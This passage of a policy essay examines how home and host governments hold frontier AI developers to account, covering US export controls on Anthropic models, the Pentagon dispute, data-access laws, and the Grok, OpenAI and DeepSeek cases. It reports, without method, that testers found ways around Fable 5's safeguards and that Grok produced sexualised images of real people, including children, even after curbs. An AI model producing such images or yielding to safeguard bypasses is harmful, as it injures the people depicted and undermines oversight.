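Whatever the rival does, the developer makes $400 million more by releasing early than by waiting. The rival faces the same choice, so both release early, although each would be $50 million better off if both waited. An expected penalty of more than $400 million for releasing early would make both wait. Both companies could therefore sincerely want a law against early release and still have good reason to break it if the fine were small.

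AI developers can't easily agree among themselves to delay releases. American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to hold back products, and a safety motive may not protect them. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding by its members. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court did not accept this as a defence. A statute could require a delay without exposing the companies to an antitrust suit.

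Amodei's own reason was that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". But he also disclosed that Anthropic had pushed back its release schedule and delayed the start of training its next model by six weeks, so the argument that no company can slow down alone is too strong for a delay of weeks. It is much more convincing for a delay of a year, given how much Anthropic has committed to spend on computing.

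### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, called Amodei's plan obvious "regulatory capture", in which companies shape regulation to their own advantage. He argued that big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, while businesses that make many small custom models can't. Smaller developers have objected too. Pielemeier and colleagues cite Canada's Cohere, which questioned who gets to define the rules.

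Economists have long had this worry. George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) argued that industries often seek regulation because it keeps out competitors. One of his examples was American trucking, where the number of licensed carriers kept falling even though thousands of applications for new licences arrived each year.

Suppose embedded evaluators, audits and paperwork cost every developer $20 million a year. That would be about 0.03% of Anthropic's revenue at its latest quarterly rate, but half the revenue of a start-up that earned $40 million. The start-up might close or sell itself to a larger competitor, even if its models were harmless.

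A revenue threshold like the $500 million one in SB 53 would deal with most of this problem. But it would also exempt a small company that released a dangerous model, and VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models that anyone can download and alter. A threshold based on what a model can do would match the danger more closely, though small companies would still have to pay for some testing to show that their models fell below it.

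A company seeking regulatory capture and one that sincerely fears AI can make the same speech, so the details of a company's proposal are better evidence of its motives than its tone. Amodei's waiting period would mostly restrict companies that use their newest models to build better ones. That description fits Anthropic much better than a start-up adapting a small model for hospitals, so Sacks's charge of regulatory capture fits the waiting period poorly. The charge is more plausible for compulsory audits, particularly if the largest developers help design them.

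Google's plan seems more open to capture than Anthropic's, because the industry would pay for FARO and the first audits would judge companies by their own procedures. But a government agency can also come to depend on the companies it regulates, for information and for its officials' next jobs. Refusing to regulate doesn't avoid the problem either, because it leaves the largest developers to write their own rules.

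Ayres and Braithwaite instead proposed giving public interest groups the same information as the regulator, a seat in its negotiations with companies and the same right to sue. A regulator would then find it harder to make a secret deal with a company, because a group with no stake in the company would know about it. For frontier AI, this would mean letting at least one such group read the unredacted evidence, under a duty of confidentiality if necessary.

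## What happens when home-country law reaches foreign customers?

Nearly all plans for supervising American developers would make them answer to American officials. Most of the developers' users live in other countries and depend on a government they can't vote for. On 12 June 2026, an order from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models for every customer in the world, three days after it released them.

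### The June 2026 export controls

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*, explains that the two models have similar technical foundations. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public with restrictions on subjects such as hacking and biology, and Mythos 5 only to trusted partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours before the launch trying to get around Fable 5's safeguards.

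Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest shareholders, then reported a way around some of them, according to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, even someone who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company couldn't sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it turned both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

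Anthropic thought the government had overreacted. It said that the weakness was narrow, that it had exposed only minor flaws, and that other companies' public models could find the same ones. It argued that applying this standard to everyone would essentially force developers to stop releasing new models. The government published neither the letter nor its evidence, so it was hard for outsiders to judge who was right.

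On 26 June, a second letter allowed some partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. Albergotti and Smith (2026), in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, counted more than 100 US institutions among these partners. Fable 5 remained unavailable. On the same day, OpenAI limited the release of a new model at the government's request.

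The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman report that Anthropic had agreed in return to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to inform it of any malicious activity. According to DW, Anthropic also committed to look for security problems and deal with them. Lutnick reserved the right to require a licence again if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Fortune (2026) reported that he described the two weeks of talks as ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with US interests.

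Ten days before the first letter, the White House had issued an executive order creating a voluntary scheme for reviewing new models. Anthropic had shown the government its model before release but still lost access to its customers. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) therefore questions how voluntary the review is. A developer has a strong reason to accept whatever the government suggests if it knows the government can cut off its foreign sales in an afternoon.

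### Did the law allow it?

US export law covers goods, software and technical knowledge that leave the country. It can also treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export. The Commerce Department can privately tell a single company that it needs an export licence by sending an "is-informed" letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that Commerce has done this fairly regularly with chip exports to China, usually naming particular buyers.

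Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds in Lutnick's letter. One is a power under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on items that might reach the military intelligence services of particular countries, including China and Russia.

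The law firm has several doubts. Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 it had also advised companies that using software remotely, without receiving the technology or source code behind it, was not an export. Most of Anthropic's customers use its models this way. A bill in Congress would give Commerce authority over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters think Commerce doesn't have it yet. And no earlier order had used the military intelligence rule to shut out every foreigner, including people who pose no obvious risk to US security, such as a nurse in Toronto.

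The government's position is stronger than this list suggests. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give a factual basis to the worry about foreign intelligence services. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) warns against assuming that courts would reject the order, because judges give the government considerable leeway on national security. The 2018 Act also exempts export control decisions from the statute normally used to challenge federal agencies in court.

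One customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers. The controls ended after 18 days, so the court may never have to decide the question.

In April, after Anthropic had chosen not to release an earlier Mythos model widely, Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* objected that no government could have stopped a wide release. It argued that regulators should be able to pause a release when a model crosses a defined threshold of harm. Two months later the US government did stop a model, but without a published threshold. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) reports that the law professor Alan Rozenshtein called this a kill switch with no coherent legal framework for using it. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but it criticized this order for not following a transparent process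 set out in statute.

### What foreign customers and governments could do

Foreign customers have very little recourse. A company in Nairobi that had built its software on Fable 5 got no warning of the US order and had nobody in Washington to appeal to. Suing would have been difficult, since the US Supreme Court said in 2020 that foreign citizens outside US territory have no rights under the US Constitution. The order even covered the British government testers who had helped check Fable's safeguards.

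Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised developers and their customers to consider whether they needed internal controls based on AI users' nationality. A business with a mixed workforce, such as a bank with offices in New York and London, might have to give two colleagues on the same project different tools because of their nationalities.

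Bracy notes in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* that the order arrived as the G7 countries were meeting. The governments' public response seems to have been mild, though the evidence is thin and second-hand. Tech Jacks Solutions reports that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, spoke about the risk of depending on a few AI suppliers, and that officials in Japan had already worried about the country becoming an "AI colony". It found no formal EU response to the order, although the EU was already planning rules on sovereign cloud services.

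This restraint may have been sensible, since the controls ended quickly and a public quarrel might have prolonged them. Governments that had treated access to American AI as an ordinary purchase now had good reason to keep a second supplier, or an open-weight model that nobody abroad can turn off.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic was already in a legal fight with its government when the June order came. In July 2025 it had won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon asked it to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those against mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without human control. Amodei said Claude wasn't reliable enough for such weapons, and that AI made possible forms of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen.

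The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that on 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with any federal agency, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, because together they imply that Claude is both too dangerous to buy and too important to do without.

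Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it, even work unrelated to defence. The formal designation followed on 3 March. It was the first given to an American company, according to R Street's *The Fable Fiasco*. On 4 March a senior Pentagon official emailed Amodei a new draft contract with the comment "I think we are very close here."

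Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, and they disagreed.

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it and had given it no chance to respond first. The law Hegseth relied on in this case concerns adversaries who might sabotage military systems, and Lin found no reason to think Anthropic would. The government's whole justification was a four-page memo, most of which its lawyers no longer defended. She struck down the designation, Trump's government-wide ban and the ban on contractors, but said the Pentagon could choose another supplier.

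An appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law on 25 September, two to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's fear of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. This concern differed partly from Lin's. Lin stressed that Anthropic can't alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it, while the majority thought the model itself might refuse to work at a bad moment. The majority also gave more weight to the Defense Secretary's judgement of that risk.

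On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case, and Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed it as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has, since 2018, reversed several rulings that favoured the executive. The San Francisco case was still before an appeals court in October, according to Wilczynski and Farrell (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. For now, the Pentagon can exclude Anthropic under one law, but the wider bans have no legal force.

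### Can a company keep its own rules against its government?

Anthropic kept its two limits despite heavy losses. The $200 million agreement was worth roughly one day of its revenue in late 2026. The label did more harm because it scared off other customers. Anthropic says it lost billions of dollars in business, though it also gained users who admired its refusal. It could absorb the losses because most of its customers were outside government. A start-up that earned half its income from defence work would probably have given in.

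Anthropic could refuse the government's terms when the government was a customer, but the June order left it no such choice, so it disabled the models the same day and argued afterwards. The Defense Production Act could have removed the choice for sales too by making refusal to sell illegal, but Hegseth never carried out his threat to use it, so no court has tested that use of the Act.

Even the limits Anthropic defended were only clauses in a contract. According to Lin's order, the company couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical way to enforce its policy. It would have had to learn of any violation from someone else.

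The rules also did little for foreigners. Anthropic objected to mass surveillance of Americans, but that objection did not cover customers in other countries, such as Brazil. Its policy for the Pentagon allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive hacking.

The dispute may still discourage other companies from setting limits. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic argued that the ruling exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Anthropic has a stake in the outcome, but the worry seems reasonable. Self-governance is worth less if a developer must consider whether each of its safety rules will annoy its home government.

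### American warrants and data stored abroad

Home-country law also reaches foreign customers' data. In 2013 US investigators obtained a warrant for emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland, and Microsoft argued that the warrant had no force there. Congress settled the question in 2018 with the CLOUD Act, which requires online services under US jurisdiction to hand over data they possess or control, wherever the data is stored. A German bank that pays an American developer to store its prompts in Frankfurt therefore gets less protection than it might expect.

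The Act has limits. To get the content of messages, investigators generally need a judge's warrant, which requires probable cause to believe the messages contain evidence of a crime. A company can ask the court to cancel an order if complying would break the law of a country that has a suitable agreement with the United States, as Britain and Australia do. Without such an agreement, its case is weaker. EU privacy law restricts the transfer of personal data to foreign authorities without an international agreement, so a company could receive an American order that it can't obey without breaking European law.

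In June 2025, a Microsoft executive told the French Senate under oath that he couldn't guarantee the company would never give French citizens' data to US authorities without French approval. He added that this had never happened.

American intelligence agencies have had broader powers than the police. Under section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, they have collected foreigners' communications from US companies without a warrant for each person. The EU's highest court struck down a transatlantic data agreement in 2020 partly because Europeans had no adequate legal remedy against such surveillance.

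### US pressure against foreign digital rules

The US government has also tried to influence which foreign laws US companies obey. In August 2025 Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, wrote to 13 technology companies, including Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. He warned that they might break US law if they censored Americans or weakened Americans' privacy and security to satisfy a foreign government. He said the EU's Digital Services Act and two British laws might lead companies to do this.

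The letter was mainly about services such as social media and messaging, and it didn't forbid companies to obey European law in Europe. But it would be awkward for AI developers, who usually train one model for the whole world. If a developer changed its training to meet a European rule on manipulation, for example, the change would also affect Americans, and an American official could call that foreign censorship. The developer could make a separate European version, at extra cost, or explain the change as its own choice.

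Trump has threatened tariffs as well. In June 2025 he broke off trade talks with Canada over a tax on digital services, and Canada dropped the tax within days. That August he threatened new tariffs and restrictions on American chips for countries that kept digital taxes or regulations. After the EU fined the social network X in December, the US trade office named European companies that could face retaliation, including the AI developer Mistral. The State Department also barred former EU commissioner Thierry Breton from entering the United States.

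The Canadian case shows that such threats can work, at least against a tax. Their effect on AI safety rules is harder to assess. They didn't stop the EU's law, since the power to fine AI developers took effect in August 2026 as planned. But they may make officials slower to use that power, and there is no public record of why a fine was never issued.

### The November 2026 chip rule

American law can also affect users of Chinese models. Chinese developers have rented Nvidia's advanced chips in foreign data centres, which let them avoid US restrictions on exporting the chips to China. Since 19 November 2026, advanced AI chips have needed a US licence if they are for data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

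A data centre in Malaysia could therefore lose access to new chips because of its customers, even though neither it nor they are American. The rule has a firmer basis than the June order in one respect, because it controls chips, physical goods that export law has long covered.

The Chinese developer Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses such access entirely, according to unnamed sources cited in The Business Times's *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Its foreign customers would wait longer for better models. Slower development might give Chinese developers more time for safety work, but such a rule doesn't require any, and a company short of chips might just as well cut its testing first.

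### Chinese law and users abroad

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires every organisation and citizen to support and cooperate with intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they learn about it. The Data Security Law of 2021 requires companies to cooperate when police or state security agencies need data for national security or criminal investigations. DeepSeek states in its privacy policy that it stores personal data in China, where these agencies can easily reach it. This is one reason several governments have restricted its app.

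Lawyers disagree about how much the intelligence law adds. In 2018 Zhong Lun, a Chinese law firm advising the telecoms company Huawei, argued that Chinese law did not oblige Huawei to plant spying tools in its equipment. Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, replied that the law's wording mattered little, because a company that wanted to refuse a demand couldn't rely on the courts to protect it. Clarke's argument is persuasive, and it means that amending the law would do little to reassure foreign users.

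| | US CLOUD Act | Chinese intelligence and data laws |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves a demand for data | Usually a judge, for the content of messages | The agencies themselves, under internal procedures |
| Data stored abroad | Covered if the company controls it | Less clearly covered, but managers in China would find it hard to refuse |
| How a company can resist | Ask an independent court to cancel the order | Complain to officials, with little hope of help from a court |
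| What the public learns | Many companies publish how many orders they receive | Usually nothing |

The table makes the United States look somewhat better than it should, because section 702 has involved more secrecy and less review by judges than the CLOUD Act. There is little public evidence of how often Chinese agencies have asked AI developers for foreigners' data. In June 2025 an unnamed US official told Reuters that DeepSeek was sharing user information with Beijing, but offered no proof. A user deciding whom to trust therefore has to judge each government more by what it could do than by its record.

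Chinese law also restricts what a developer can tell foreigners. A developer can't give foreign courts or police any data stored in China without official permission. Under rules from 2021, makers of network products must report security flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days. The rules also forbid sharing unpublished flaws with foreign organisations other than the affected product's maker. It isn't certain that these rules cover AI models. If they do, a developer that found a serious flaw in its model might have to tell the ministry before it could warn a hospital in Jakarta that uses the model.

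In a parallel American case, Anthropic refused to show a British parliamentary committee the full METR report, but it did so by choice, for commercial reasons. A Chinese company that chose to be open with a foreign regulator might be breaking the law.

Open-weight models avoid many of these problems. A hospital that runs a Chinese model on its own computers sends no data to China. But the model may still behave in ways its developer trained into it to satisfy Chinese content rules. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, found in September 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives about four times as often as the American models it tested. CAISI works for a rival government, but other researchers can check its result because the models are public. The US government has also used its buying power to influence models. A July 2025 executive order directed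 federal agencies to buy only language models that met its standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality.

China could also use its own export controls to cut off foreign users. In 2020 it put content recommendation algorithms on its list of restricted technologies, which gave it a say over any sale of TikTok. It could presumably add frontier models to the list. Foreign users would then lose any service run from China, but could keep the open-weight models they had already downloaded.

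### Accountable to whom?

A home government has powers over a developer that no customer, shareholder or foreign regulator has. Foreigners can benefit when that government is strict, even if they have no influence over it. If Fable 5 was dangerous, Lutnick's letter protected hospitals in every country, including those that had never bought anything from Anthropic.

But a home government has good reason to care most about its own people. In the earlier example, a $500 million delay would avoid a 2% chance of an accident that would cost the developer $5 billion and outsiders $50 billion. Suppose the home country would bear the developer's loss but only $10 billion of the outsiders' loss. The delay would then save that country an expected $300 million and the world an expected $1.1 billion. A government that counted only losses at home would allow the release. It would order the delay only if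 more than $20 billion of the outsiders' losses fell at home.

The same government could also be too strict with foreigners. If it cuts off users abroad, they suffer most of the harm from losing the model, and they don't vote in its elections. The example leaves out the developer's lost foreign sales, which a home government would notice. Those lost sales may help explain why the June controls lasted only 18 days. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* says it remains unclear how much competitive pressure influenced the decision.

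A home government can also use its power for purposes other than safety. Hegseth punished Anthropic for keeping a limit on its model, and Lutnick acted three months later because he thought the limits on another model were too weak. R Street objects to the administration using export controls without published criteria against a company it already disliked. Nobody has shown that dislike motivated the June order, and the reported weakness was a plausible reason for it, but published criteria would have made the motive easier to judge.

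Anthropic now answers to the Commerce Department for more than it did in May. It has promised to report malicious activity and work on security protocols, and the department can punish it for failing to. The original order lacked these elements of accountability. But the arrangement rests on letters that the government never published, so foreign users can't tell whether Anthropic is keeping its promises. The department could share what it learns with other governments, but none of the reported conditions requires it to.

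## How do developers respond to what host countries expect?

Host countries can't count on a developer's home government to protect their people, so they need some power of their own over the company. That power depends mostly on what the developer would lose by ignoring them.

### What gives a host country leverage?

Access to its customers is usually the most valuable thing a host country can withhold. The EU has about 450 million people and many businesses that can afford frontier models, so few developers would readily give up that market.

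Fines work only if a government can collect them. European data protection authorities have fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, more than €90 million. Clearview has no office in the EU, maintains that European law doesn't apply to it, and has apparently paid nothing. A developer with an Irish subsidiary and European bank accounts couldn't easily avoid paying.

Some governments make foreign companies appoint a local representative. Under the EU AI Act, a developer based elsewhere must name one before it offers a general-purpose model in the EU, unless the model is open source and poses no systemic risk. The representative keeps the model's documentation ready for officials. If it has reason to think the developer is breaking the law, it must resign and tell the EU's AI Office why. South Korea's AI law has required large foreign companies to name a representative since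 January 2026, but the maximum fine for not doing so is only about $20,000.

Brazil's Supreme Court went much further in 2024, when Elon Musk's social network X closed its Brazilian office and refused to name a representative. The court blocked X and took money from the local accounts of Starlink, another of Musk's companies. X named a representative, paid its fines and was back online within six weeks.

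New EU product liability rules will let victims sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative, as well as the manufacturer, when a product comes from outside the EU. The rules cover products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and treat software, including AI, as a product. A victim has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. An importer that might have to pay for a developer's mistakes has a good reason to ask whether the developer skipped any tests. But only individuals can claim, so a hospital could not recover money it lost in a cyberattack. A patient injured in the attack could claim, but would need to show that the model itself was defective and not just that a criminal had used it.

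A government that has no other way to influence a developer can order internet providers to block its service. Blocking is quick, but it cuts off lawful users, and determined users can get around it with a virtual private network. Blocking also doesn't affect open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

Countries with small markets have less leverage over developers. Suppose a country threatens to block a developer unless it meets a safety rule that would cost it $20 million a year, and the developer makes $5 million a year in profit there. The developer would do better to leave. If ten such countries made the same demand together, $50 million of annual profit would be at risk, and the developer would do better to comply. A small country acting alone can still win a change that costs less than $5 million a year, such as a filter on certain images.

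In *Grok*, Trajano (2026) makes a similar case for cooperation in Southeast Asia. She argues that if each country decides separately whether to ban or allow risky AI tools, people may stay unprotected where safeguards are weakest.

### The choices open to a company

In 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI responded in three ways within about a month. It first withdrew ChatGPT from Italy. On 25 April it gave users everywhere a way to keep their conversations out of training. Three days later it restored ChatGPT in Italy with two additions that did not apply outside the EU: an age check for Italian users and a form on which people in the EU could object to the use of their personal data.

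A company will tend to apply the strictest rule everywhere when running a second version would cost more than following the rule, and otherwise to change its product only where the rule applies.

A company can also withhold some of its products from a host country. Meta's licence for Llama 4, an open-weight model family released in April 2025, gives people and companies based in the EU no right to use its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. When Meta began withholding such models in 2024, it said the reason was that European regulation was unpredictable. Withholding a product complies with the host's rules in a sense, but it leaves people there with fewer products and may make other governments wary of regulating.

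Companies can also ask their home government for help. In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would work with President Trump to push back against foreign governments that were going after American companies. Whether or not any company had asked for them, the tariff threats and visa bans that followed that year made strict rules riskier for a host country to enforce.

A company can also sign a voluntary agreement, as most large developers have with the EU or Britain. This lets it show goodwill and influence the details while avoiding most of the legal risk.

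### Grok's sexualised images

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of X could get Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress people in photographs. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, reports that the results included at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. Four host governments reacted in quite different ways:

| | What officials did | Where it stood in early December 2026 |
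|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | Blocked Grok on 10 January | Access restored on 1 February, on conditions |
| Malaysia | Blocked Grok on 11 January and appointed solicitors to start legal proceedings | Access restored on 23 January |
| United Kingdom | Demanded an explanation by 9 January and opened an investigation on 12 January | Investigation open; no finding announced by its last detailed update, in October |
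| European Union | Opened an investigation on 26 January | No decision; a separate ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect on 2 December |

Public anger alone achieved little. *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal* (Kurtenbach, 2026) reports that journalists who asked about the images at first received only the reply "legacy media lies". On 9 January, the day of the British deadline, the company limited image editing to paying users. But according to TechSpot, this only stopped free users from editing images through public replies to Grok. They could still edit images on X's website or by long-pressing a picture in the app.

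On 14 January X announced two larger changes, quoted in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026). The Grok account would no longer let any user edit photos of real people to put them in revealing clothing. X would also stop users generating new images of real people in bikinis or underwear, but only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal", which included Britain.

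The timing suggests that official action moved X more than embarrassment did. X made its announcement four days after Indonesia's block and two days after Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened its case. But California's attorney general announced an investigation that same day, and France, India and Brazil were also pressing the company, so nobody outside X can say which mattered most. Pressure from California, where many of X's users and potential plaintiffs live, might have been enough by itself.

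The changes were also less complete than they sounded. The Associated Press found the editing tool still available to free users the next morning. Nine journalists then tested Grok with photos of themselves for Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). From 14 to 16 January, the chatbot produced sexualized images in response to 45 of their 55 requests, according to dev.ua's *Grok continues to create sexualized photos of people without their consent*, sometimes after they had told it that the person in the photo was vulnerable. Grok's public account, meanwhile, had stopped producing such images in large numbers, so X had done better at fixing what the public could see, as had the pulp mills that dealt with visible steam.

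Indonesia and Malaysia could act quickly because, according to Trajano, they already had the legal tools and had used them to block pornography and gambling websites. Malaysia lifted its block on Grok 12 days later, after a meeting with X. Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026) quotes the regulator's statement that X "has confirmed" the required measures, so the decision rested at least partly on the company's own account. Indonesia waited 22 days and obtained a written commitment from X to follow Indonesian law. Marketech APAC's *Indonesia restores conditional access to Grok AI following X Corp commitment* adds that officials can review the arrangement at any time. X therefore has something to lose in Indonesia if officials find that it has broken its commitment.

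Britain has much greater formal powers. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) explains that the regulator can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the most serious cases can ask a court to have the site blocked. But the law Ofcom enforces was written mainly for content that users share with each other. Katten's *Ofcom's investigations into AI platforms* notes that the law does not cover some chatbots that let people talk only to the chatbot itself. According to Digital Policy Alert, Ofcom decided on 3 February that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in this case, so it could pursue X over images that users posted there but not xAI, which built the model.

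Ofcom got some results without a fine. It found that accounts with no proof of age could sometimes see pornography on X, and X fixed this as soon as Ofcom raised it. In May, X also promised to handle reports of illegal hate and terrorist content better. Its first quarterly report showed faster reviews, though Telecompaper's *Ofcom updates on X content monitoring and Grok investigation* says Ofcom still had concerns about how well X was taking the content down. Both results fit the bottom of the enforcement pyramid, but neither dealt with the images that started the case.

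The EU's slow progress is harder to excuse, because the Digital Services Act already requires X to assess the risks of its service. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok, and that one rated the spread of child abuse images as a "low risk item". She argues that the Commission should stop platforms from choosing which of their products to assess, and she doubts that new bans will help if officials don't enforce the rules they have. The Commission had earlier fined X for breaking transparency rules, in a matter unrelated to Grok. That fine did lead to changes, and the Commission accepted X's plans in July 2026, according to dpa-AFX's *EU-Verfahren* (2026). By then, more than two and a half years had passed since the case began.

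Countries that blocked Grok got promises from X within weeks, but there is little public evidence that X kept them. The British and European investigations may establish what X did wrong and cost it much more, but almost a year later they had done neither. A government could reasonably restrict the dangerous feature at once while it investigates.

### Canada and OpenAI after Tumbler Ridge

In February 2026 an attacker killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Owen and Hayes (2026) report in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* that OpenAI's automated systems had flagged the attacker's ChatGPT conversations several times in June 2025, and that employees had debated telling the police. OpenAI banned the account but didn't alert the police, and the attacker then opened a second account.

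Canada had no law that clearly required OpenAI to report such a user. Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, summoned the company's safety team to Ottawa, and ministers threatened to legislate unless the company changed. Two days after the meeting, OpenAI wrote to Solomon, promising to set up a direct contact for Canadian police and get better at detecting people who repeatedly broke its rules on violence (Reuters, *OpenAI outlines steps to boost safety measures*, 2026). The company also said it would report the same account if it were discovered today.

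Public anger and the threat of a law got OpenAI to make these promises within about two weeks of the shooting, without any sanction. The promises required fairly little of OpenAI, and some repeated changes it had already made. The police contact was only for Canada. OpenAI also said it would adapt its criteria for contacting the police to the Canadian context, so people in other countries can't assume that the same rules apply to them. Solomon said the company would also apply its new standards to old cases, but a company spokesperson did not confirm this to BetaKit (*OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*).

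OpenAI was less willing to hand over evidence about what had gone wrong. In April, Solomon said that Canada's AI safety institute had gained access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" and was writing a report (meadowlakeNOW, *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols*, 2026). But the main dispute was about what staff had actually done, which protocols do not record. In September, British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said OpenAI had refused to give the province the attacker's chat history (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, 2026). In October, OpenAI asked a court to review an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce certain documents (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026).

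OpenAI may have had legitimate reasons to resist disclosure, since chat histories are private and the documents could be used against it in court. But it also makes commercial sense for a company to make promises about its future conduct more readily than it releases documents about its past conduct, because a promise costs little and the documents could help people win large damages.

British Columbia also sued OpenAI, filing the case in California. The company's staff, records and money are there, so a judgment would be easier to enforce than one from a Canadian court. But the province has to rely on the courts of OpenAI's home country, and most poorer governments would struggle to pay for a case like this.

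It isn't obvious how often a developer should report users to the police. If a stricter rule led OpenAI to report one in 100,000 of ChatGPT's 1.1 billion monthly users by mistake, police would receive the names of about 11,000 harmless people a month. Owen and Hayes want a revised online harms law to cover chatbots. Such a law would let a legislature decide how to balance privacy against safety, a decision a company now makes after a phone call with a minister.

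### DeepSeek in Italy and South Korea

DeepSeek's app became hugely popular around the world in January 2025. The two governments that restricted it that winter were responding to their officials' worries about what the Chinese developer did with personal data, not to a public outcry.

On 28 January Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek what data it collected, why, and whether it stored the data in China. The company replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. On 30 January the authority called this answer completely insufficient and ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. The app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores.

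South Korea's privacy regulator sent similar questions the same week. DeepSeek appointed a local representative, admitted that it had paid too little attention to Korean law, and on 15 February suspended new downloads. In April the regulator found that DeepSeek had sent users' data, including the prompts they typed into the chatbot, to companies in China and the United States without consent. DeepSeek stopped transferring the prompts, published a Korean privacy policy, and let users refuse to have their prompts used for training. The regulator did not fine DeepSeek, and the app returned to Korean stores at the end of April.

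Market size can't explain why DeepSeek cooperated in South Korea but not in Italy, because Italy has slightly more people. The Korean regulator had offered a clear way back into the market, and DeepSeek may simply have learned from its difficult two weeks in Italy. Either way, DeepSeek made the most useful changes when it was both losing new users and talking to the regulator.

DeepSeek later cooperated with a different Italian authority. The competition regulator opened a case in June 2025 because the chatbot didn't warn people clearly enough that its answers could be false. The case ended around the turn of the year, when DeepSeek made binding commitments to improve its warnings or face a fine of up to €10 million. DeepSeek had accepted a legal duty under Italian law within a year of saying that European law didn't apply to it.

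Regulators can also reach a company with no local office through app stores. In June 2025, after DeepSeek ignored a request to withdraw its app, Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content. Both companies have a lot to lose in Europe if they ignore such a report, but a developer can still offer its chatbot through a website.

These restrictions were mostly local. The Korean changes gave Koreans more control over their data, but DeepSeek had no obligation to offer the same control to users in Kenya.

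### Who signed the EU's code?

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed all of the EU's voluntary code:

| Decision | Developers |
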